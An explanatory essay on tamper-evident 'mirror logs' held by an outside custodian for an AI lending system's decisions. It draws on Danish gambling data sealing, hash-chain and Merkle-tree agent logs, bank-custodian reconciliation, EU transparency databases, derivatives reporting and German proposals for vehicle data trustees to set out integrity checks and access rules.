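The authority also learns when the operator made the seal, because the calculation can't have started before the token existed and must have finished before the token closed. In between, the operator has the starting value and all the files, so it can change a morning's bets in the afternoon and recalculate everything. The instructions require the operator to calculate each checksum in "near real time", but the authority can't tell from the closing value whether it did. Shorter tokens would leave less time for changes.

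The changing keys could provide some protection against intruders. If the operator deletes each key after use, someone who breaks in later can't recalculate the checksums of earlier files. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey developed this idea for secure logs in the 1990s. But deleting the keys doesn't stop a dishonest operator, who can keep the starting value.

Another weakness is that the checksum isn't a signature. The authority also knows the starting value, so it could alter a file and calculate a matching closing value. A court would therefore have to trust the authority's record of what the operator sent. This may be good enough for gambling supervision, where the main worry is the operator, but a mirror log should also protect an honest bank from a careless or dishonest custodian.

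Operators sometimes fetch a token they turn out not to need, for example as a spare for a backup storage system. They close it by sending the word "empty" instead of a checksum. The authority can therefore account for every token it has issued, but it has only the operator's word that there was nothing to seal. An operator can also leave a bet out before calculating the first checksum, and the seal will still be valid. Denmark also has operators report daily totals, which the authority can compare with the files.

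The system also has to handle ordinary faults. If an operator can't get a new token in time, it keeps using the old one and reports the problem. If the operator later finds certain kinds of error in data it has already sealed, it resends the data under a new token and leaves the faulty files in place. The certification programme of Spillemyndigheden, the Danish gambling authority, likewise defines a log as data that nobody can manipulate after recording.

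### Tamper-evident logs for AI agents

Researchers have recently built similar logs for AI agents. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a system that records what an agent intended to do, which rules it had to pass, who approved the action and what happened. It links the records in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 of them. It then combines each tree's root with the previous published value:

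*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

*M*ₜ is the root of the new tree, and *R*ₜ is the value the system publishes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. If the operator deletes a whole group of 100 records, the next published value no longer matches the remaining records.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions, including the last two records. The table shows how often each design detected the change.

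| Type of tampering | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle tree | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Creating a second version of the history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed only changes to the last record, because no later hash depended on it. But the results in the first two columns would be worse against a dishonest operator, because the attacker in these tests changed a record without rebuilding the hashes that followed. An operator that controls the whole log could rebuild the chain from any position, and the trees too if nobody else had the roots. The published roots therefore matter most for the bank.

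Hashing added little delay. The full system took a median of 48 microseconds per record, compared with 20 for an ordinary text log, and needed 512 bytes instead of 272. The slowest 1% of records took about 30 milliseconds or more, because the system was finishing a tree and signing the message to the blockchain. It could do this work in the background.

Most of the records came from a simulated agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed 38 real actions by a coding agent and found a similar pattern, but that is a very small sample.

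Publishing one root for every 100 records costs an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 records on a cheap secondary network, or $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. These figures combine measured computing work with assumed prices. At the same prices, a bank that published one root an hour would pay about 6 cents a day on the cheap network and $165 on the main one.

A mirror log probably doesn't need a blockchain. The main advantage of a blockchain is that two organisations in a dispute don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust, but a mirror log has a custodian from the start. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor. A blockchain could still serve as an additional witness.

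Beshane also groups records into Merkle trees. For each group, the system signs a statement containing the tree's root, the number of records, the first and last sequence numbers, and the hash of the previous statement. Building and signing a tree of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds. Checking one record's proof took 4 microseconds, and checking the signature took another 26. If the time kept growing in proportion to the number of records, the bank could seal a full day's records in about two seconds.

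Beshane's software requires the auditor to get the public key from a separate source, because a forger could replace a record, its signature and any key stored next to them. Even then, someone who controls the signing key can sign two different histories, and someone who controls the whole machine can restore an older version of the log that passes every check. An outside copy of the latest signed root would expose both, although records that the system hadn't yet sealed could still disappear.

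Every entry in Kao's design is the same size, partly so that its length doesn't reveal what kind of event it describes. With 16 processor cores, the prototype produced about 280,000 signed entries a second from artificial data. Kao works for a company that has applied for patents on parts of the implementation.

All three prototypes suggest that the cryptography is fast enough for a bank. None of the tests included an independent custodian, so they are weaker evidence of how the arrangement would work between two organisations that don't trust each other.

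### False records, missing records and blame

A record that was already false when the bank hashed it will pass every proof, and so will any false entry an intruder adds after breaking in. Bindschaedler and colleagues follow Schneier and Kelsey in assuming that nobody can trust entries written after an intruder has taken control of the machine. Earlier entries are still protected against later tampering if their root is already held outside the bank. If the bank discovers that someone broke in at 14:00, an investigator can still use the last root it lodged before then to check whether anyone has since altered the records that root covers.

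If a bank's refusal never reaches the recording software, it leaves no gap in the Merkle tree. Consecutive numbers don't reveal the omission either if the bank numbers only the records it keeps. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly don't aim to ensure that every decision is recorded. Remote attestation of the recording software could help, but they leave it to future work.

Certificate Transparency discourages omissions because browsers reject certificates without a receipt, so websites have little use for them. A loan refusal, however, takes effect whether or not the custodian has a record of it, unless a law makes refusals valid only with a receipt.

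A check fails in the same way whether the data was changed deliberately or by accident. In 2021, a certificate log run by the company DigiCert failed because a single bit had changed in its stored data, probably through a hardware fault. DigiCert had already signed a root based on the wrong bit, so it couldn't repair the tree and had to stop adding certificates to the log.

To find out whose copy has changed, a court needs signatures from both sides. In the dispute over the two scores, the result depends on which signatures survive:

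| Valid signatures | What the court can conclude |
|---|---|
| None | At least one copy is wrong, but it could be either |
| Only the bank's, covering the custodian's copy | The bank did issue a record with a score of 617, but perhaps not in March |
| Only the custodian's, covering the bank's copy | The custodian did accept a record with a score of 571 |
| Both, on the same root | The copy that no longer matches the root has changed |

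The last case is conclusive only if both the bank and the custodian kept their signing keys secret. Someone who stole the bank's key in November could sign a false refusal and date it 14 March, but they would also need the custodian's key to forge a receipt from March.

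## How the two copies are kept in agreement

The bank and the custodian can both follow every rule and still end up with different logs. If nobody resolves the innocent differences as they arise, an investigator a year later may find thousands of differences and be unable to tell which ones matter.

### How honest copies drift apart

The simplest cause of a mismatch is a network failure. The bank sends the record of a refusal, but the connection drops before the record reaches the custodian. Sometimes the record arrives and only the receipt is lost, so the bank's software sends the record again and the custodian has two refusals for one applicant. Giving each record a unique number solves most of these problems. When the custodian receives a number it already has, it can discard an exact duplicate and return the original receipt. If the contents differ, it should keep both versions and ask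 the bank why.

A record that the bank stamps 23:59:58 on 14 March may reach the custodian at 00:00:01 on 15 March. If each side assigns records to days by its own clock, their totals will disagree for both days. They could agree to use the bank's time for this, and the custodian's time only to check whether a record arrived late.

A software update can change a record without changing its meaning. Suppose the bank's new software writes an income as 31,000.00 instead of 31,000. The amount is the same, but the hash is different. The custodian's own database can cause the same problem by reformatting numbers, so the custodian should keep an exact copy of the data it received and calculate hashes from that copy.

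Changing a record format can cause many records to be rejected, even when companies have time to prepare. In April 2024 the EU changed the format in which companies report derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Companies had 18 months to prepare, but according to ESMA, the European Securities and Markets Authority, the databases that receive these reports rejected 20% of records at the start, compared with an average of 1.4% before the change. The rate later fell to between 1% and 2.5%. Companies also had to convert about 12 million open contracts to the new format by October, and 2% of these were still in the old format the following February.

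Denmark handled a similar change for online gambling in 2012 with a strict cut-over. The Ministry of Taxation set the switch for midnight, Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), on 1 June. No file could mix the two formats, and an operator that had switched couldn't go back, even if its new data had faults. The start of the reporting day also moved from Danish midnight to UTC midnight, which is two hours later in summer. One daily total covered 26 hours so that the bets from those two hours were counted.

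The two logs also diverge if the bank corrects a mistake in its own log without telling the custodian, which then cannot distinguish the correction from tampering.

### Waiting for the receipt or sending records afterwards

The bank can wait for the custodian's receipt before it acts on a decision, or it can act first and send the record afterwards. The table compares the two for a bank that makes 2 million decisions a day.

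| | Wait for the receipt | Send every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Added delay | The trip to the custodian and back, perhaps 30 ms | None |
| Custodian offline for an hour | About 83,000 decisions have to wait | About 83,000 records queue at the bank |
| Bank's storage destroyed | The custodian has every decision that took effect | Up to about 7,000 recent records are lost, or more if the custodian was offline |
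| Dishonest bank | Can't change a record after acting on it | Can change a record until it sends it |

The bank could avoid a bottleneck by holding decisions in a batch and requesting one receipt for the whole batch every second, instead of waiting for a receipt for each decision in turn.

Availability is a bigger problem. If the bank's system and the custodian's each work 99.9% of the time, each is down for almost nine hours a year. A bank that waits for receipts has to stop during both sets of failures, which add up to about 17.5 hours if they don't overlap. Waiting also doesn't rule out every mismatch. If the custodian stores a record but the receipt gets lost, its log will include a decision that the bank may never have put into effect.

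A bank could decide on a loan immediately but hold any refusal letter until the receipt arrives. If the custodian failed for an hour, some letters would go out an hour late, which hardly anyone would notice. Urgent hospital alerts can't wait, but waiting seems worth the inconvenience when an AI agent is about to make a large payment.

### The daily comparison

Whichever method the bank uses, the two sides need to compare their logs regularly. A daily reconciliation could work like this:

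1. The bank numbers its records in sequence and gives each one a UTC time. The custodian adds the time of arrival.
2. After midnight UTC, the bank calculates the day's totals, such as the number of decisions, the number of refusals and the amount lent. The custodian calculates the same totals from its copy.
3. The custodian compares the totals, looks for gaps and repeats in the numbering, and checks the hashes. It sends the bank a list of every record that is missing, late, duplicated or different.
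4. The bank has a fixed period, perhaps three working days, to explain each difference and send any missing records or corrections.
5. The custodian reports unexplained differences to the regulator and keeps the list permanently.

Hashes reduce the work in the third step, because if the two copies have the same Merkle root for a batch, nobody has to compare its records one by one.

Denmark's online gambling rules contain a working version of the second step. Version 2.0 of the Danish Gambling Authority's reporting rules, dated May 2024, requires an operator to save its game data in SAFE and file an "End of Day" report by 04:00 UTC the next day. The report gives the number of games, the stakes, the winnings and the operator's commission. The operator files a separate report for each type of game and each currency. Poker tournaments and some pool games are exempt.

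The operator must take these totals from the system that runs the games, or another system that has the information, rather than add up the files in SAFE. If a software fault kept 500 bets out of SAFE, a total based on the SAFE files would omit them too and appear to match, while a total from the gaming system would be 500 higher.

A bank could likewise take its totals from the system that pays out loans and prints letters, instead of from its decision log. This is a good check against accidents but a weaker one against fraud, because the bank produces both figures and could leave a decision out of both systems.

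The bank and the custodian also have to agree in advance which copy prevails if they can't explain a difference. Relying on the signatures and receipts would be fairer than always preferring the custodian's copy, which would be simple but could override an honest bank's record because of a fault in the custodian's storage. The version that a valid receipt covers counts as the bank's record for that day, whichever side still has it. A missing record that the bank supplies later counts as evidence only from the date of its late receipt.

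### Correcting a record without erasing it

Danish operators may not delete anything from SAFE during the required storage period, even incorrect data. To correct a bet, the operator sends a cancellation that repeats the original details and identification number, then a new entry with a new number. If the operator sent the same bet twice by mistake, it sends two cancellations and one correct version.

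If an operator reports a win of 100 kroner on a fixed-odds bet when the player should have won nothing, it corrects the error by adding an entry for −100 kroner. To correct a daily total, the operator files a replacement that identifies the faulty report. The faulty report stays in storage.

The Danish Gambling Authority distinguishes changes to the game from errors in the reporting. If an operator cancels a Monday bet on Tuesday because the player had a right to withdraw it, Monday's total stays the same and the cancellation counts on Tuesday. If the operator misreported Monday's bet, it must notify the authority and date the correction so that it counts on Monday. The corrected bets should then match the daily total, which was often already correct.

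Operators also have a general duty to tell the authority when they discover or suspect an error, or expect data to be late. The authority then has reason to be more suspicious of an unexplained gap than of one the operator announced.

Suppose the bank makes only five decisions on 14 March. The record of the second never reaches the custodian because the connection fails. In the fourth, the recording software writes down a loan of 20,000, although the bank lent only 2,000. The totals that night are:

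| | Bank's loan system | Custodian's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 5 | 4 |
| Refusals | 2 | 1 |
| Amount lent | 19,000 | 37,000 |

The custodian has entries 1, 3, 4 and 5, so it can easily tell that entry 2 is missing. The wrong amount is harder to locate because the bank's decision log also gives 20,000 for entry 4, so the two logs and their hashes match. Only the total from the loan system shows an excess of 18,000, and the bank has to check its payments to find the cause.

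The next day the bank sends entry 2 again with its original number and time. It leaves entry 4 alone and adds two new entries. The custodian then has:

| Entry | Content | Received | Effect on amount lent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Granted 5,000 | 14 March | +5,000 |
| 2 | Refused | 15 March | 0 |
| 3 | Granted 12,000 | 14 March | +12,000 |
| 4 | Granted 20,000 | 14 March | +20,000 |
| 5 | Refused | 14 March | 0 |
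| 6 | Cancels entry 4 | 15 March | −20,000 |
| 7 | Granted 2,000, replacing entry 4 | 15 March | +2,000 |

The amount lent is now 19,000. The number of decisions is five, because the cancellation counts as minus one. An investigator can still see that entry 2 arrived a day late and that the bank first recorded the wrong loan amount.

Totals alone wouldn't catch every error. If the custodian were missing one loan of 5,000 and had another loan of 5,000 twice, the two errors would cancel out in the total, but the numbering would still reveal both.

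### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The European Commission already holds a huge collection of records of online platforms' decisions, many of them automated. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must submit the reason to the Commission's public database, which opened in September 2023. Platforms also publish regular reports with totals, so researchers can compare those totals with the database.

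An early comparison, *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023), covered all 353 million entries that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. A significant fraction of the data was inconsistent, either internally or with the platforms' own reports, and X had the most inconsistencies.

*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) looked at Instagram alone. For the period of its third report, Instagram reported 17,991,379 account terminations, but the database had only 12,560,641, about 30% fewer. For the fourth, Instagram reported 18,462,723 and the database had 23,721,798, about 28% more. Lost records can't explain the database's higher count in the fourth period. Differing definitions are a plausible cause, since Instagram's reports count account "terminations" and its database entries refer to "restrictions". The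 paper also quotes an outside audit that found Instagram had no fully standardised process for reconciling its reports with the database.

The Commission then tried to make the reports easier to compare by requiring standard templates from July 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) tests the result on the first reports in the new format, which cover the second half of 2025. It uses all 630 million database entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in those six months. The table gives the paper's figures, in millions, for actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms and conditions. These actions make up the vast majority of moderation.

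| Platform | Database | Platform's report | Database compared with report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 7% more |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 5% fewer |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 9% fewer |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 35% fewer |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 96% fewer |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 97% fewer |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 | 99% fewer |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 | 2% more |
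| X | None | 20.87 | All missing |

Some of the gap probably comes from categorizing the same action differently in the database and the report. Snapchat's database entries include 1,755,538 actions that followed a notice of illegal content, but its report lists only 2,961. Different categories can't explain the whole gap, because Snapchat submitted only 2.45 million entries of all kinds, while its report lists 19.79 million actions.

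The delays also varied widely. The law requires platforms to submit entries "without undue delay", and LinkedIn usually did so on the same day. Pinterest submitted nothing for 16 days in October but caught up the following week. TikTok had 36 days without submissions and a median delay of 17.6 days. X had 52 such days and a median delay of 30.9 days. A custodian that received a bank's records a month late would have little protection against changes made before they arrived.

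Reconciliation has to compare important fields as well as counts, because two copies can have matching totals but differ on what happened. YouTube's report and its database entries gave almost identical counts of moderated advertisements, but the report attributed a much larger share of these actions to automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database entries as fully automated.

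The standard templates made a systematic comparison possible for the first time, but the figures still differed. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell from the data why, or which set is more accurate. They suggest that platforms may have separate teams or software for the two duties. They recommend clearer definitions and automatic checks before publication, which would also help a mirror log.

### Trades that both parties report

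EU rules on derivatives use a stronger check, because the reports it compares come from different companies. When a bank and an airline agree a contract on the price of fuel, each normally has to report it to a trade repository, a company that collects such reports for regulators. Repositories pair the two reports and compare them. A mistake by the bank should show up as a difference from the airline's report, whereas a mirror log would copy the mistake.

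In 2025, about 184,000 companies and other parties reported 13.8 billion events under these rules, according to the webinar slides for ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2026). ESMA measures how many records differ between the two parties' reports. The latest figures come from the full report, and the exact figures for 2024 come from the previous year's edition.

| Problem | Mid-2024 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
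|---|---|---|---|
| Different numbers of open trades | 33.91% | 20.5% | About 10–12% |
| Different numbers of open positions, which can combine several trades | 55.16% | 22.17% | About 10–12% |
| A report with no matching report from the other party | About 30% | | About 10–12% |

The improvement is real, but the mid-2024 starting point makes it look larger. Those figures date from shortly after the change of format, when many companies were still having trouble with the new reports. The remaining problems are more concerning, since they still affected around a tenth of records at the end of 2025, more than a decade after reporting began.

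A bank with a 10% mismatch rate would have 200,000 differences to explain every day. A mirror log should have a much lower rate, because the custodian receives a copy of the bank's record instead of another company's description of the same event. But there will probably be many mismatches in the first months after a launch or a format change, and a regulator shouldn't treat every one as a sign of misconduct.

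Persistent follow-up appears to help. ESMA and 18 national authorities pursued 228 reporting problems at 86 companies. A year later, 149 of them (65%) had shrunk by at least half. ESMA attributes this largely to the authorities' work, although there was no comparison group. When two parties report different numbers of trades, the authorities can't know in advance which one is wrong, so they may have to contact both, sometimes in different countries.

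Keeping the two copies in agreement is expensive. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (July 2026) identifies two-sided reporting as one of the three largest costs in financial transaction reporting. Companies told ESMA that most of this cost came from matching reports, investigating differences and correcting them, rather than from submitting the reports.

ESMA now wants the financial company to report for both sides whenever it trades with a non-financial one, as it already does for smaller non-financial companies. The airline would still have to give the bank any details the bank couldn't be expected to know. Non-financial companies make up about 55% of the companies that must report but less than 10% of reported trades, so many companies would save work while regulators lost relatively little cross-checking. In the longer term, ESMA wants a single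 system where companies report each transaction once for several laws. It could be in place by the second half of 2031, according to Linklaters' *ESMA’s final report proposes annual net cost savings*.

ESMA rejected a complete move to one-sided reporting because regulators would lose the independent data they use to check whether reports are consistent and complete. ESMA was looking for ways to cut costs, so the decision is fairly strong support for a second source. The decision also suggests concentrating on comparisons that find important errors instead of matching every field.

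### Finding decisions missing from both logs

Comparing two logs can't reveal a decision that is missing from both. Trujillo and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not detect any action that a platform left out of both its report and the database. No second company reports a loan decision, but the applicant usually has a letter that could be checked against both logs.

A custodian or consumer organisation could collect refusal letters and look each one up in the mirror log. Suppose the bank left a fraction *f* of its decisions out. A randomly chosen letter then has a probability of 1 − *f* of being in the log. With *k* letters chosen independently, the probability that all of them are there is (1 − *f*)ᵏ, so the probability of finding at least one gap is:

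1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If the bank left out 1% of decisions and the custodian checks 300 letters, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The number of letters doesn't depend on the size of the bank, but it rises quickly if the omissions are rare:

| Share of decisions left out | Chance of finding a gap with 300 letters | Letters needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
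| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

For a bank that makes 2 million decisions a day, 0.1% is still 2,000 people a day. The test is good at detecting large, systematic omissions, but it will almost certainly miss a single deliberately hidden refusal unless the applicant comes forward.

Sampling is more effective where omissions are most likely. Suppose a quarter of all decisions are refusals, and the bank leaves out 1% of its decisions, all of them refusals. Then 4% of refusals are missing, and checking 74 refusal letters gives a 95% chance of finding at least one omission.

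The formula assumes that a letter is equally likely to be sampled whether or not its decision is in the log. Letters from people who complain don't meet this condition. If the bank hides the cases it expects to cause trouble, complaints will reveal gaps faster than the formula predicts. If the bank can guess who will complain, it can record those cases properly and leave out others. The custodian should therefore choose people at random where it can, and not tell the bank which letters it has.

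Each letter also needs a number that leads to its record. Entries in the DSA database, for example, don't directly identify the post or user concerned, so someone told that a platform has removed their post can't easily check whether the database has an entry for it. If the bank printed the record number on the refusal letter, the applicant could ask the custodian to look it up. A missing record would still need an explanation, because the letter could be forged or the record could be late.

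Other companies' totals can cover every decision instead of a sample. If a credit reference agency answered 2 million requests from the bank in a day and the custodian received only 1.9 million records, somebody should find out what happened to the other 100,000. Some applicants may have withdrawn, and the bank may have checked others twice, so the totals would rarely match exactly. A sudden change in the gap would therefore be more informative than its usual size.

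Some decisions leave the affected person with no record of them. An employer's AI system may reject a CV without anyone telling the applicant, and a benefits agency may not tell people that its system selected them for investigation. Checking for missing log entries in these cases would require a duty to notify people, or another company's records of the same events.

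## Who may read the copy, and on what conditions

A full copy of a bank's loan decisions would interest many people besides rejected applicants and the courts that hear their cases. The police might want to know what a suspect earns, and a divorce lawyer might look for a spouse's hidden income. The custodian therefore needs rules on who may see which records, and someone has to check that it follows them.

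The most detailed proposals for rules on who may read the copy concern cars. A vehicle data trustee would be an independent body that holds records from cars with automated driving systems and controls who gets them. In Germany, an insurer, a motorists' club and a road safety council have asked for one, so far without success.

### The Allianz proposal

Kreutner, Lauterwasser and Gwehenberger proposed storing driving data both in the car and with a neutral trustee in *Investigating Accidents Involving Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019). All three worked at the technology centre of the insurer Allianz. Insurers have an interest in such data because they pay for accidents and would like to recover the money if the car's software was at fault.

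The basic record shows whether the driver or the car was in control. It contains the time and position whenever the system switches on, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or reports an error. Kreutner and colleagues give the example of a driver fined for speeding while the car was driving itself. If the only record is in the car, the driver has to take the car to a workshop or an expert to prove who was in control. After a sale or a bad crash, the car may not be available.

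Under the proposal, the car sends encrypted data to the trustee, which may release it only to authorised parties, in authorised situations and within a scope set by law. An insurer may be an authorised party, for example, but it has no right to the data if there was no accident. Even after an accident, it shouldn't receive a month of the driver's journeys.

One of the paper's two examples follows an insurance claim:

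1. The car's owner reports an accident, asks the insurer to establish the cause, and authorises it to get the data.
2. The insurer sends the trustee a request about that accident. The request contains a vehicle ID generated for the authorisation, not the owner's name.
3. The trustee checks the request, encrypts the data again for the insurer and sends them over a secure channel.
4. The insurer analyses the data. If necessary, the trustee also sends them to the carmaker, for instance to improve the product.

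In the other example, the owner wants to see the data without involving the insurer, perhaps to find out whether the data is incriminating. The owner can ask the trustee directly or go through a lawyer, an expert or the central vehicle register. The trustee could also answer an anonymous request, because it doesn't need to know whose car it is. The vehicle ID would then have to be kept secret like a password, because anyone who learned it could read the data.

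The owner's permission to use the copy for settling a claim shouldn't cover using it to improve the product, because that is a different purpose. The proposal's own example therefore already goes beyond its purpose.

Both examples also start with the car's owner. A pedestrian hit by the car can't authorise access, and would need a legal right to the data or a court order. Kreutner and colleagues do want the trustee to be neutral towards the other party in an accident, and to obey court orders without the owner's permission. A rejected loan applicant is in much the same position as the pedestrian, because the bank owns the system. An AI mirror log therefore needs access rules that start from the affected person, not the system's owner.

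Kreutner and colleagues also describe a working group, including Allianz, that put "consent" first among its principles for access to vehicle data. In a position paper that October, Allianz (2019) put "legitimate interest" first. This is a much looser test, since an insurer, a carmaker and a prosecutor could each claim a legitimate interest. A law would have to specify which interests count.

Under the position paper's proposal, the car would also delete its data after a successful transfer. Deletion protects a driver who sells the car but leaves the trustee with the only copy. The car should at least keep a cryptographic commitment to the data.

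The motorists' club ADAC wanted a trustee to hold a copy in addition to the one in the car, because a second copy makes manipulation harder. In *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen* (2019), ADAC was also stricter about access, accepting release to third parties only where the Road Traffic Act expressly allowed it.

### What German law provides

In June 2026, the German Road Safety Council (DVR) was still asking for a trustee to control access to cars' records. Its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Datenspeicherung über automatisierten Fahrbetrieb gesetzlich regeln* (2024, last updated 26 June 2026), calls for a law requiring cars to transfer their records to a neutral store as soon as possible. Under its proposal, the trustee must have no economic interest in the data and no possible liability for an accident, which would exclude carmakers and, presumably,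 insurers such as Allianz.

The Road Traffic Act doesn't provide for a trustee. Its current text (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909), which includes amendments up to May 2026, treats two kinds of car differently. The "keeper" in the table is the person or company responsible for running the car.

| | Automated car with a driver (§ 63a) | Driverless car (§ 1g) |
|---|---|---|
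| Data | Time and position when control changes, the car requests a takeover or a fault occurs | 13 kinds, including position, speed and software version, during events such as accidents and near misses |
| Authorities | Those that punish traffic offences, on request | The Federal Motor Transport Authority and the body that approves the operating area, on request |
| People with legal claims | Keeper must arrange the release if the car was in the accident and the claim requires the data | Can demand the data from the keeper on similar conditions |
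| Researchers | Anonymised accident data | Non-personal data, through the Federal Motor Transport Authority |
| Deletion | After six months, or three years if there was an accident | Authorities must delete their copies when they no longer need them, at latest three years after the car leaves service |

The injured pedestrian has a right to the data under this law but has to get them from the keeper, who may be the defendant. If a trustee held the data, the pedestrian would not have to rely on the keeper for them.

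Section 63b lets the transport ministry decide by regulation where an automated car stores its data. The ministry could perhaps use this power to require an outside store without a new Act, but it is less clear that it could give a trustee power over access. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), mentions no such regulation in its list of the main legal steps up to May.

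The research service identifies two problems that a trustee might reduce. Uncertainty about insurers' access to data can delay claims, and insurers trying to recover money from a carmaker often can't prove a specific breach of duty, partly because they have limited access to the system's data.

These problems have had little urgency because hardly any of these cars are on the road. In April 2026, no vehicle in Germany had an operating permit for driverless use. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had approval for systems that let the driver look away from the road, but both announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering them because of high costs and low demand. The trustee is still a proposal, and nobody has tested it at scale.

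### Why carmakers want to keep control

European carmakers have generally favoured the "extended vehicle", in which the car sends its data to the maker's server and outsiders get the data from there. The main argument for this is security, because every extra connection to a moving car gives attackers another way in.

*Datentreuhänder im Automobilbereich* (2024), an explainer from the German digital industry association Bitkom, sets out several difficulties with using a trustee but takes no position for or against one. Under UN Regulation 155, the maker is responsible for a car's cybersecurity from design to disposal. If a trustee had its own connection to the car, the maker could be answerable for a risk it didn't control. Bitkom asks who would pay if the trustee's access caused damage or broke the law, and expects customers would typically blame the maker even if it had done nothing wrong.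 It also points out that existing technical systems can do some of a trustee's work.

These are good reasons to stop outsiders from sending commands to a car, but weaker reasons to stop its records from leaving. Bitkom itself accepts that harm to the car's safety isn't the most obvious risk when a trustee only reads data through an established route.

Vehicle inspection bodies want to take control of data access away from the maker. *Trusted and independent TrustCenter ensures safe automated and connected driving*, a position paper from their international association, CITA, proposes a body that would act on the government's behalf, verify the identity of everyone involved, and release data according to defined usage profiles. CITA argues that independent inspectors need a car's original data throughout its life because software updates can change how the car drives. Inspectors also have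 a commercial interest, since they sell inspections.

The road safety council (DVR) objects on grounds of conflict of interest. Its *Stellungnahme zur Ausgestaltung des Fahrmodusspeichers nach § 63a StVG* (2021) calls it unsuitable to store the data, even temporarily, solely with a party that may be liable. On this view, the maker shouldn't hold the data on its server before it reaches the trustee.

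A compromise may be possible if the car's recorder signs and numbers every record before the maker's server forwards it. Somebody would still have to check the recorder's software, and the council wants regular vehicle inspections to include that check.

The security argument is weaker for a bank, which can send copies to a custodian without giving it access to the loan system. The liability argument still applies, because customers may well blame the bank if the custodian leaks the records. The law should therefore make the custodian responsible for data once it has issued a receipt.

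### Rules for each reader

The table adapts these ideas to the loan system. The last column gives the source of each rule that has one. The other rules are suggestions.

| Reader | Purpose | Trigger | Fields released | Who approves | Who is told | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising authority | Check that the bank follows the rules | Scheduled check, or a written reason for named records | Structured fields without names, or full records if necessary | Custodian | Bank, after the check | Only data the task requires: Road Traffic Act, § 1g |
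| Accident investigator | Find the cause of serious harm | Reported incident | All records from a set period around it | Two custodian employees | Bank and injured people | Limited period around the event: Kreutner and colleagues |
| Court | Decide a dispute | Court order | Records the order names | Judge | Both sides | Release without the owner's permission: Kreutner and colleagues |
| Police | Investigate a specific crime | Warrant | Records the warrant names | Judge | Person concerned, later if notice would defeat the purpose | Exception to prior hearing: Road Traffic Act, § 41 |
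| Affected person | Check or challenge a decision | Own request, no reason needed | Own record and its inclusion proof | Custodian, after an identity check | Nobody else | Direct request: Kreutner and colleagues. No charge: Road Traffic Act, § 39a |
| Operator | Restore lost records | Reported data loss | Its own records | Custodian | Supervising authority | None |
| Insurer | Settle a claim | Specific loss | Fields the claim requires | Bank, plus the applicant if the data identify them | Applicant | Specific loss and permission: Kreutner and colleagues |
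| Researcher | Study patterns such as discrimination | Approved project | Data that don't identify anyone | Custodian and an independent panel | Public, through a list of projects | Non-personal data for research: Road Traffic Act, § 1g |

Under the EU AI Act, the supervising authority can already ask for the operator's log, but the custodian's copy would let it look for problems without warning the bank. If several authorities have access, each should see only its own part of the copy, as in the Dutch gambling vault.

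The accident investigator needs a much wider selection of records for a loan system than for a car. For cars, Allianz suggested recording about 30 seconds around a crash. If a faulty update made a bank's model reject thousands of people, the investigator would need the records from before and after the update, including approvals.

The German rules for police are looser than those in the table. Authorities that punish traffic offences don't need a court order to get data about who was driving, although they can get only as much as they need for the case. That may be reasonable when the data is just a few times and positions. But a loan record contains a person's income and debts, which could be useful in almost any financial investigation, so a judge should approve each release.

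The affected person shouldn't have to go through the bank or give a reason for the request. The custodian shouldn't tell the bank who has asked, because that would reveal which applicants are likely to complain. If an applicant finds no record of the refusal, the custodian can investigate before the bank has time to prepare an explanation.

An insurer's right to read the copy is less straightforward for loans than for cars. A bank that insures against its AI system's mistakes is the policyholder, but the record is about the applicant. The bank's permission is enough to let the insurer see the scoring model's version number, but it shouldn't be enough to let the insurer see the applicant's income.

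Researchers can often work with totals or with records that don't identify anyone. ADAC wanted such statistics so that consumers could find out how often cars in automated mode have accidents. A mirror log could also show whether a bank rejects similar applicants at different rates in different districts, if the method for hiding identities is good enough.

### Controls on the custodian

A custodian also needs controls on its own access, because even if it enforces these rules perfectly against outsiders, its employees could still look up a neighbour's loan.

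With *two-person approval*, one employee checks the request and another, preferably in a different team, releases the record. The software can enforce this if the custodian and another organisation each hold part of the decryption key. Technicians can repair a database of encrypted records without reading them. Bitkom asks whether a trustee's support staff would always need the data holder's consent for access, but it would be better if most of them never had access.

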